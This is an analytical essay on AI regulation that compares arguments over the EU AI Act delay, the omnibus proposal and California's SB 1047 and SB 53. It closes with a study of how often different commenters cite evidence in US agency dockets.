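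The letter asserts these claims without giving a cost figure or an example of a company that planned to leave. The executives also conceded that a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release "must be enforced", and all of these cost money. They were therefore objecting to the extra cost of the Parliament's text compared with the system they preferred, in which the law would state broad principles and an expert EU body would apply them. They did not say how large that extra cost was. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped to organise the letter, told Reuters that the main target was the Parliament's move from regulating risks to regulating a technology.

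Three governments took up that point in November, while negotiators were settling the final text. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI and not in the models themselves. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047 the following year. The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any separate tier of duties for the most powerful ones, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Authorities would impose no penalties at first, but the EU could add them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the codes during an observation period.

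The paper warned of administrative burdens that would hinder innovation but did not estimate them. Its better argument was that such rules were untested. That was true, and it made the benefits as uncertain as the costs. The governments lost on the main point, since the final Act has a separate tier for models with systemic risk, but they got part of what they wanted in its voluntary codes of practice.

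### Draghi, Vance and European competitiveness

The argument that regulation would hinder innovation gained a more prominent advocate in September 2024, when Mario Draghi published *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission. He praised the aims of the AI Act and of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, according to heise's *Draghi competition report*. But he warned that the two laws' complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI. ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) reports the figures behind his concern: American companies received 61 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 per cent and EU companies 6 per cent.

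Those figures show that Europe was behind, but the AI Act's duties cannot be the reason, because the Act had been in force for only about six weeks when the report came out and its first bans were almost five months away. Investors may have held back because they expected the law to be costly, but the funding shares do not show how much of the gap was due to that rather than to expensive energy, divided capital markets or the head start of American companies.

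Draghi returned to the subject a year later in a speech, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025). He called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and asked the EU to pause the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks". He cited research showing that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for EU companies compared with American ones, but gave no such figure for the AI Act. He also said that the first bans had taken effect without major complications and that the code of practice and guidelines had clarified the duties of model developers. He did not ask for a pause in the general-purpose rules. Pausing the high-risk rules would not reveal all their drawbacks, because some will become visible only when companies have to comply.

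At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US vice-president JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He said the GDPR burdens small companies with legal costs, but gave no estimate of such costs for the AI Act. At about the same time, American developers were attacking the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, called the code's requirements "unworkable and technically unfeasible", as Quinn reports in *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*.

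### What was late, and by how much

The claim about lateness is much easier to check. It concerns four kinds of help that the Act's timetable took for granted.

The most important were the harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission's omnibus proposal still listed a "lack of harmonised standards" for the high-risk requirements among its reasons for delay. *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an undated letter from small technology companies in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, uses a broader count of 45 necessary technical standards, 15 of them already published, and predicts that nearly half will be unfinished when the high-risk rules begin in August 2026. Both statements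 can be true, because a company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply only after the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

National authorities were late too. Member states had to name them by 2 August 2025, but the Alliance counted eight of 27 that had designated market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale. This also held up the private firms that check products against the Act. Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, which represents such firms, told Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that no state could formally approve them until its own authorities existed. The Alliance added that only one member state had a working regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies test AI systems before sale, though the Act gave states until August 2026 to set one up.

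The Commission was behind with its own guidance. In November 2025 it listed twelve sets of guidelines it was still preparing, including those on which systems count as high-risk and how to meet the requirements. The code of practice for general-purpose models was due on 2 May 2025, KFGO reported, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, three weeks before the duties for those models began.

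Nobody in the debate disputed how late the standards were, but the consequences varied by product. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so most providers of high-risk systems could have complied without them by working out for themselves what the Act required and documenting their reasons. That costs more and leaves a risk that an authority will disagree. The Alliance argued that large companies could use their compliance teams to handle this risk, while small ones would have to guess or stop developing. The problem was more serious for some biometric systems, such as remote identification by face, because Article 43 of the Act requires an approved outside body to assess them if no harmonised standard exists. A provider in a country that had approved no such body might have had no practical way to comply at home.

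### The calls for a pause in June 2025

Poland, which chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2025, brought the idea of a pause to the EU's ministers. For a meeting on 6 June, it circulated a Council paper summarising its consultations, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). According to the paper, stakeholders suggested postponing a digital law if tools such as standards were not available, using the model of the "stop-the-clock" law that had just postponed the EU's corporate sustainability rules. The 13 organisations that the paper lists as attending the Polish round table in April were all industry associations or alliances.

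Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, wanted any delay to depend on whether tools were missing. He told Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, that the EU should consider pausing the general-purpose rules if the code of practice was late, but he warned against an unconditional pause. He said some feared that the start date would never arrive if it depended on the standards, while others thought a fixed six-month delay might leave everyone in the same position when it ended.

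Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, suggested postponing every part of the Act not yet in effect by two years, citing the "scale and complexity" of the requirements. That is closer to an argument about cost, because the Act would be just as complex two years later. Spain's minister supported simplification but not deregulation, and said the task was to synchronise clocks, not stop them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. She added that the discussion itself was creating uncertainty and had made companies less willing to take part in the preparations.

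Some supporters of a pause moved from the late standards to broader complaints. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, objected that the Act would take effect without common standards (quoted in VinciWorks, *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out*). He also said that it could leave Europe behind technologically (reported in Biometric Update, *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act*). Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Helzer and Torres (2025) called the Act "not ready" and in the next sentence said that its demands were "already penalizing developers and small businesses". When they wrote, only the Act's bans and a duty to train staff in using AI applied. Companies may well have been spending money to prepare, but Helzer and Torres would have needed examples to show that the Act was already penalizing anyone.

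CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, linked its call for a pause to the €3.4 trillion that AI was supposed to bring the EU, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. Like the trillions that American opponents cited against SB 1047, this figure is an estimate of the value of AI, not of the cost of a law.

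### The chief executives' letter of July 2025

The best-known request came on 3 July, in a letter titled "Stop the Clock" from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. Reports differ on the number of signatories. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, counted the chief executives of 44 companies, while heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counted 46 companies, forums and associations. Shortly afterwards, RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* listed 50 organisations. The letter on the initiative's website has 58 names, including representatives of all 50, so the list evidently grew. Twenty of the 58 people also signed the 2023 letter. One of them is Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who helped organise the first letter and represents the group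 behind the second.

The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the general-purpose rules. The general-purpose rules were due to apply in 30 days. The pause was meant to allow "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules". The first purpose belongs with the argument about lateness, and the signatories supported it by pointing out that standards were unfinished and the code of practice had not appeared. The second assumes that the rules were too heavy. The signatories referred to "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation but didn't identify an article of the Act they wanted to change, give a cost figure, or cite a product that a company had delayed or dropped. They mentioned detailed proposals but didn't include any.

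The letter also doesn't explain why the pause should last two years. If companies only needed the standards, they could have asked for a fixed period after the standards came out. The small companies in the DIGITAL SME Alliance did this, asking for the high-risk rules to start no earlier than August 2027 and at least six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were working.

Nils Rauer of the law firm Pinsent Masons said in the firm's *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) that the letter's signatories accepted the need for regulation and were concerned with legal certainty. That fairly describes most of the letter, but the signatories also asked for simpler rules, which they would have had no reason to do if they wanted only certainty.

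### From refusal to proposal

The Commission rejected the letter's request the next day. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the deadlines were set in law. He had already told Kroet (2025), for *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, that companies had longer than they suggested, because the Commission would start enforcing the general-purpose rules only in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for models already on sale. Six days after the refusal, the Commission published the code, which removed the best reason for pausing that part of the Act.

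The high-risk standards were still missing, and by autumn several governments had accepted a delay. Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, supported it, along with Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal, according to Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. The Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked what the point of the rules was if companies could not comply. "It's our fault if we're not ready", she said. Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reports that in late September member states were split over the delay.

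On 19 November the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. It still refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, but it now proposed delaying those for high-risk systems. The only reason it gave was that preparations for the high-risk rules were running late.

Other parts of the same proposal did rest on the cost argument. The Commission wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments to encourage such training. It also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, and to extend some concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. None of these changes depended on a late standard. The Commission justified them with an estimate of savings and with consultations, including 513 responses to a call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small companies.

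The European Commission carried out no formal impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and offered no policy options it could usefully compare. That is hard to accept for the delay, which had obvious alternatives: a shorter postponement, one for small companies only, or one limited to requirements without a standard. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Armangau that members of the Parliament might resist the omnibus partly because it had not gone through the usual assessment.

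The table compares the main requests with what the Commission proposed and what the EU adopted.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Czech deputy minister, in Andrews | Two-year delay | Two-year delay |
| Polish deputy minister, in Bertuzzi | Delay only if the code is late | Delay only if standards are late |
| Chief executives' letter, EU AI Champions Initiative | Two-year delay | Two-year delay |
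| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | No request | Until August 2027 at least, and six months after standards and other aids are ready |
| Draghi, September 2025 | No request | Pause until the drawbacks are clearer |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | No delay to the main duties | Until standards or other aids are ready, with final deadlines |
| Law adopted in 2026 | No delay to the main duties | 16 months for listed uses, 12 months for regulated products |

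The chief executives got two-thirds of the delay they wanted for listed uses and half of it for regulated products. Mistral and Black Forest Labs got no delay to their main duties as providers of general-purpose models. The banks, insurers and manufacturers that signed gained more.

Legislators also chose fixed dates over the link to standards that Poland and the small companies had asked for. Companies can now plan for a known date, as the chief executives wanted when they asked for "predictable rules" in their letter. But if the standards are late again, companies will face the original problem in December 2027, when the rules will start without them.

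### Objections to the delay

The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) went to the Commission six days after the chief executives' letter. It was signed by 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC, and nine individuals, most of them academics. They wanted the Commission to enforce the Act as it stood and to base any change on evidence, a full impact assessment and public consultation. They feared that an amendment about dates would become an opportunity to weaken the rest of the Act. The November proposal partly confirmed this fear, because it also changed the provisions on training and registration.

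They also blamed industry for the late standards. Company experts do much of the work in standards bodies, and the letter cites research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on their influence over what standards contain, but it gives no source for the claim that industry caused the delay. Member states and the Commission missed deadlines that companies did not control.

A more persuasive objection is that people preparing a law have less reason to finish on time if they expect a delay. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, called this a "vicious circle" after a September 2025 round table with regulators and member states, where participants discussed states that put off naming their authorities. Bertuzzi noted the same risk for companies working on the standards. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, told Andrews that his office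 had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He still wanted the EU to carry on, because he thought giving way at the first opposition would make its plans look unserious.

Consumer groups pointed to the people the postponed rules would protect. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Armangau that a biased model could deny someone a loan or raise their insurance premium without their knowledge. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply to such decisions, but lenders will not have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight until December 2027. BEUC's director, Agustín Reyna, described the Commission's plans as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That is an exaggeration in the case of the high-risk delay, which small software companies had campaigned for and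 which also benefits hospitals' suppliers and recruitment firms.

A delay also hurts some businesses. A company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 must compete for 16 months with rivals that have put off the expense. Firms that assess products have likewise prepared to sell a service that few customers will need yet. These losses depend on whether buyers value early compliance and how much of the work the companies would have done anyway. Eduardo Ustaran, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, advised companies in June 2025 to keep preparing even if the EU postponed the rules.

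### The complaint that the omnibus changed too little

Many who had wanted lighter rules were disappointed. CCIA Europe welcomed the delay in November 2025 but called for "bolder" changes, including a higher computing threshold for systemic risk. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of developers with the heaviest duties, but it had nothing to do with late standards.

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 businesses were describing the EU's whole simplification campaign as slow, costly and complicated. It summarises *Politico*'s interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies from several industries. They were discussing about a dozen bills, on subjects from chemicals to defence, so their frustration is only weak evidence about the AI omnibus.

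The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus delayed the requirements without solving this, with changes "more cosmetic than real". Her conclusion about the omnibus is hard to avoid for anyone who accepts the cost argument, because the Commission itself wrote in November 2025 that its proposal would not affect the substantive requirements for high-risk systems.

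## The reply that safety rules and innovation do not conflict

Some supporters of the rules answered these predictions by weighing any lost innovation against the rules' benefits. Others said that a government could have both safety and innovation, so there was nothing to weigh. That reply is also a prediction, because it implies that a rule will prevent little innovation or will encourage as much as it prevents. It needs the same kinds of support as the opponents' claims.

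### Wiener's "light touch" bill

Senator Wiener called safety and innovation the "dual goals" of SB 1047 in an open letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He also described it as "a light touch, basic safety bill" (Goldman, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, 2024). Supporters argued that the bill mostly required developers to do what they already did or had promised to do. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that most companies already tested their models to comply with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The bill would make such testing a legal requirement, which a later president could not simply rescind. After the veto, Wiener praised the large laboratories' commitments but said that voluntary promises "rarely work out well for the public" (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener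 Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

These claims are supported by an argument from existing practice, but neither man estimated the extra work. Hendrycks was right that the order was fragile, as the next administration revoked it. The argument is weaker for developers that had made no commitments. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models that the bill might affect.

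The claim that a bill is light is also in tension with the claim that it is necessary. If a company would keep its promises anyway, a law that enforces them adds little burden and little safety. The law matters most when a company is about to skip a test because a rival is ready to release, and then the company has to spend the time it would have saved.

Wiener's open letter also misdescribed the bill when it said that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Even after the August amendments narrowed enforcement, the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed this power among its remaining concerns.

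### Anthropic's list of benefits and costs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that regulation of this kind was premature. On 21 August, after legislators adopted many of the company's amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain of this.

The company saw three main benefits. Developers would have to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, whereas some had none and nothing stopped others from making misleading statements about theirs. Liability would depend partly on the quality of the protocol, which would reward developers whose protocols worked. Companies would have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more capable models.

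Anthropic feared that state requirements for auditors could divert audits from the most important safety questions. It also objected to the short deadline for reporting incidents, the checks on cloud customers, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. It expected these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

Anthropic gave no cost figures, so its claim also rests on argument. As a company that would have had to comply, it knew more than most about whether compliance was feasible. But it already had a safety protocol, so it would have spent less than a rival starting from nothing, and it might have gained from a law that made rivals catch up. Its statement that the burden was feasible "for companies like ours" is therefore good evidence about developers with established safety teams but weak evidence about others.

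### Newsom's figures for California

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he said that California had proved it could protect communities while its AI industry thrived, and that the law "strikes that balance". In support, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) reported that the state had 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and, in 2024, 15.7 per cent of American AI job postings, compared with 8.8 per cent in Texas. More than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups that year went to the Bay Area.

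All of this happened before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show how the law affects innovation, and Newsom's claim that the law would do no harm was only an assertion when he made it. At most, the evidence suggests that California's earlier regulations had not driven the industry away, and even showing that would require an estimate of how large the industry would have been without them. A year before Newsom cited the 32 companies as proof that regulation and innovation go together, he had cited them in his message vetoing SB 1047, alongside a warning about curtailing innovation.

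### Trust as a reason to use AI

The European Commission went further and argued that rules could increase innovation. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, it wrote that mistrust "would slow down AI development", because people who see AI endanger safety or rights are unlikely to accept it. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) quotes this passage.

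The argument works only if a rule makes products safer, buyers believe they are safer, and they buy more as a result. The extra sales must also exceed what developers spend on compliance. A hospital that fears buying faulty diagnostic software might well buy more once an outside body has checked it. A shop that wants software to write product descriptions probably isn't held back by fear, so a rule would only raise the price.

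Bradford's best example of a company profiting from trust comes from privacy. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether other companies' apps could track them. Apple's advertising revenue soared, while Meta, which depended on tracking, expected to lose billions of dollars a year. Apple's gain was observed, but some of it came at Meta's expense. Bradford also treats Apple's privacy practices as a business strategy and not only a response to EU law, so the case also suggests that companies can profit from trust without a rule.

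A position paper, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), uses older industries to argue that safety rules and innovation don't conflict. For airline passengers in the United States and Canada in 1959, the risk of a fatal crash was about 1 in 25,000 per flight. After decades of stricter regulation, the risk in the United States or the EU is about 1 in 29 million. Those figures measure safety and don't show whether regulation produced more new aircraft or fewer. Part of the improvement may also come from better engines and navigation that airlines wanted anyway. Eguiluz and colleagues also define innovation as responsible innovation, so a product that a safety rule prevents may not count as innovation at all. That definition removes part of the conflict.

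The Commission's stronger argument was that without the AI Act, member states would pass their own AI laws, so the fair comparison was between one set of rules and many. This argument holds only if authorities apply the Act consistently. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that they may not. He notes that some countries may put data protection authorities in charge and others product safety authorities, which may interpret the same principle differently.

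### Bradford's "false choice"

Bradford's main argument is that Europe's digital rules do not explain why it has no Google or Amazon. European companies account for less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73 per cent. She attributes the gap mainly to four other causes:

- Companies in Europe must expand across many languages and national laws. In a 2019 survey, more than 60 per cent of European businesses called VAT procedures a significant obstacle to trading across the EU.
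- Capital markets are shallower, so growing companies find less money.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks.
- The EU has no active immigration policy for attracting foreign talent.

Bradford supports this by noting that the EU did little to regulate the digital economy before 2010, yet Europe produced no companies comparable to Google, which started in 1998, or Facebook, which started in 2004. The EU's 2000 law on platforms, like the American one, even protected them from liability for what users posted. Her critics have a partial answer in Europe's 1995 data protection law. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argues that strict privacy rules held back European internet start-ups in those years. Bradford replies that the 1995 law was weaker than the GDPR.

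Her argument is strong against anyone who blames regulation for the whole gap, but much weaker as a reason to think that regulation does no harm. Suppose Europe has 10 large technology companies, the United States has 100, and Europe would have had 12 without its digital rules. The rules would then explain only two of the 90 missing companies, as Bradford would expect, but Europe would still have lost a sixth of the companies it could have had. The same caution applies to *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), which attributes to regulation about 2 per cent of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States.

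Bradford accepts that the GDPR imposed real costs, especially on small companies, and that it is hard to measure the relative weight of her four causes. She wrote in 2024 that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about AI rules. She supports her account of Europe's past with observed evidence, but her claim about the AI Act rests on argument.

### Conflicts that lawmakers can remove and conflicts that remain

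Lawmakers can remove a conflict between safety and innovation by making a rule cheaper to follow without reducing the protection it gives, unless the costly part of the rule is also the part that protects people.

Duplicate reporting is the easiest conflict to remove. A company in the EU may have to report one cyberattack under several laws. *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (European Commission, 2025) proposes a single entry point for all these reports, so authorities would still get the information and the company would do less paperwork. SB 53 likewise provides a way for developers to meet California's incident-reporting duty through federal requirements, as Newsom (2025) explained in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*.

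Publishing standards before duties begin saves companies from repeating work, and it harms no one if the standards are on time. If the standards are late and lawmakers postpone the duties, the people the rule protects have to wait longer for that protection, even though the Commission presented its package as upholding Europe's safety standards.

Exempting small firms removes the conflict between safety rules and innovation only if those firms pose little danger. That was a reasonable assumption for frontier models while dangerous capabilities required enormous training runs, but it becomes weaker as training gets cheaper. The assumption is doubtful from the start for high-risk uses, since a vendor with ten employees can sell hiring software that rejects thousands of people.

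Meyers found that several features of the AI Act already limit needless burdens. For example, providers of high-risk systems need only deal with risks that they can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. He thought simpler reporting would help too, but concluded that "the real burden of the law is likely to be its substantive demands". Better drafting can make those demands clearer, but companies would still have to pay to meet them.

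Developers can shorten the delay that safety testing causes, but they cannot always eliminate it. Suppose a developer needs six weeks to check whether a finished model gives help with weapons. It could cut the wait before release to two weeks by testing earlier versions during training and hiring a second team. The remaining two weeks are unavoidable because the final version may behave differently from the earlier ones. If the tests find a serious danger, the release may be delayed by months, as the rule intends.

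Liability for open-weight models also leads developers to hold back some safe models, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Defining harm more narrowly can reduce the number held back. But however the law is worded, developers can't know in advance what strangers will do with a model, so they will remain somewhat cautious about releasing safe models as long as they may be liable for dangerous ones.

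Lawmakers also have to decide when to act. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a warning that early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. Anthropic called this a "genuinely difficult dilemma" and recommended rules that adapt quickly. But adaptable rules are harder to plan for, as Meyers points out. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, so a company might design a product believing it is exempt and later find that it isn't.

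### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The same California senator wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, so comparing the bills tests how far redesign can go. The table below compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53, based on *California’s SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | How lawmakers dealt with the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty | Gave up the protection |
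| Shutdown capability | For models and derivatives the developer controls | No duty | Removed most of it in August 2024, then gave up the rest |
| Duties before training | Security measures, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | No duty before training; large developers publish a safety framework | Kept part of the protection |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments | Gave up the ban, kept some disclosure |
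| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of computing cost, 30 per cent for a repeat | $1 million per violation | Gave up most of the deterrent |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Removed most of it, but gave up reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone |

The reporting deadline in SB 53 is the best example of good design. Developers get more time to report most incidents than under SB 1047, but less time for the most urgent ones. Some protection is still lost, because SB 53 requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, while SB 1047 required one for any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 also avoids some duplicate paperwork by letting developers meet the duty to publish a transparency report with the system card or model card they release anyway,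 according to *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (ZwillGen, 2025), a law firm's summary.

In August 2024, legislators narrowed SB 1047's shutdown duty, which answered opponents' best objection, about copies of open-weight models. The final text also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Dropping the duty in 2025 therefore gave open-weight developers little further relief. But it removed the legal requirement that a company be able to stop its own model, although a company that runs a model on its own servers probably can anyway.

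The two sides' interests were directly opposed on penalties, because a lower maximum reduces both a developer's legal risk and its reason to obey the law. For a model with $500 million of computing costs, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to $150 million for a repeat. SB 53 sets the maximum at $1 million per violation.

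SB 53 is stricter in a few ways. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must cover risks from their internal use of models. The law also has no minimum training cost, so a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report even if the training was cheap.

Overall, lawmakers resolved a small part of the conflict through the design of the rules and most of it by dropping protections. Anthropic's letter of August 2024 helps show what they gave up. The company supported transparency but warned that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 goes somewhat further by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protecting whistleblowers. But a large developer could publish a modest framework, follow it and describe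 it truthfully without breaking the law.

How much safety California lost depends on whether the dropped duties would have worked. Poorly run audits might have produced little but paperwork, as Anthropic feared. Developers' experience under SB 53 since January 2026 can show how burdensome the surviving duties are, but not what the dropped ones would have prevented.

Newsom's word "balance" describes this history better than the claim that safety and innovation never conflict, because striking a balance means accepting less of one thing to get more of another.

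### What each side gains politically

Opponents who call the conflict unavoidable don't have to say which clause is too expensive. They can treat annual audits and a public safety report as the same threat, and keep their position when legislators amend a bill. The argument can also be used against almost any law. Bradford records that members of Congress used it in 2021 against antitrust bills, saying the bills would slow innovation or weaken the country against its competitors. One of them was Representative Lofgren, who later opposed SB 1047. If voters and legislators accept that every rule reduces innovation, a rule's supporters have to prove a danger before anyone discusses the wording.

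Supporters who say that safety rules and innovation do not conflict can win over people who like technology companies but also want protection from them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, said after the veto: "We don't have to choose when we deserve both." The claim is especially useful to politicians from California, where AI companies are large employers and taxpayers. When Newsom signed SB 53, he could present it as a law that worked with AI companies without "submitting to industry", as Gutierrez reported for the *Los Angeles Times*. KQED's less flattering headline was *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

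Arguments also tend to lose their qualifications when people use them in politics. The U.S. Congress (2025) lists Bradford's article among the documents for a House hearing in May 2025, when members were considering a ban on state AI rules. The article's title was easy to use as a slogan against the ban, but the article leaves open what effect AI rules have. In a newspaper essay that August, Bradford (2025) urged Europe not to abandon its leading role in AI governance out of "misplaced fear", a firmer judgement than her article supported.

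Denying the conflict also weakens supporters' position. Someone who has promised that a rule costs nothing cannot easily defend it as worth its cost once a company shows what it would spend on compliance. Anthropic thought SB 1047 had suffered from a similar problem, and told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had underrated collateral damage "until very late in the process".

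## How much evidence each side gives lawmakers

Neither the letters against SB 1047 nor the chief executives' letter on the AI Act included an estimate of what the rules would cost. But these are only a few prominent letters among the thousands that governments receive. Several research groups have counted or categorized what companies, campaign groups and academics tell governments about AI. These studies show who cites sources and who wants strict rules, but they don't test whose predictions are right.

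### Citations in comments to US agencies

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also invite comments when they are only gathering information. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 of these proceedings, called dockets, that concerned AI and led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They removed 10,452 comments that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664 comments.

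A language model then searched each comment for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To test it, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. About 80 per cent of the citations the model extracted matched theirs, and it found 81 to 90 per cent of the ones they had marked, depending on the type of citation. Another model sorted organisations into businesses, trade associations, civil society groups, universities and government bodies, and classified 84 out of 100 test cases correctly. The researchers kept only its high-confidence answers, so the final data may contain fewer mistakes.

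Random sorting errors would tend to make the groups look more alike, so they probably didn't produce the gaps in the table below. A more serious problem would be if the model missed citations more often in companies' comments than in others. The researchers give error rates only for all commenters together, so this remains possible.

Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared the groups at equal length. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented several times. The last column multiplies each ratio by four, the number of citations their model predicts for a business comment of typical length.

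| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95 per cent confidence interval | Predicted citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | | 4.0 |
| Trade associations | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

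The four groups that cited more than business did not differ reliably from one another in total, but they cited different kinds of sources. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the rate of business comments. Companies cited mostly websites, a category that includes news articles and company blogs. Civil society groups cited significantly more of every type of evidence than business did. Tran and colleagues write that the same is true of every other group except individuals, but their figures do not fully support this. Universities, for example, did not cite reliably more laws or government documents than companies did.

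These groups also don't correspond to supporters and opponents of regulation. Anthropic, which told Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, would count as a business, and the Californian academics who opposed the bill would count as university commenters. Tran and colleagues mention an older study by Hemmerich and colleagues that did sort comments by position. It found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources that had not passed peer review or had conflicts of interest. The AI study did not record commenters' positions on regulation, so it cannot test for the same pattern.

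### Companies and their trade associations

Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual companies did, and government documents 2.3 times as often, but they cited research at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a "division of labor": companies write informally and leave the legal and regulatory arguments to the associations that represent them. If so, counting only the evidence in companies' own comments understates how much industry provides.

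The suggestion is plausible, but the researchers did not match companies to their associations, so they cannot show that a company cites less because its association cites more. Associations may simply employ more lawyers and former officials, who cite statutes by habit. Individual companies can also make legal arguments, as Andreessen Horowitz did when it challenged SB 1047 under the Commerce Clause.

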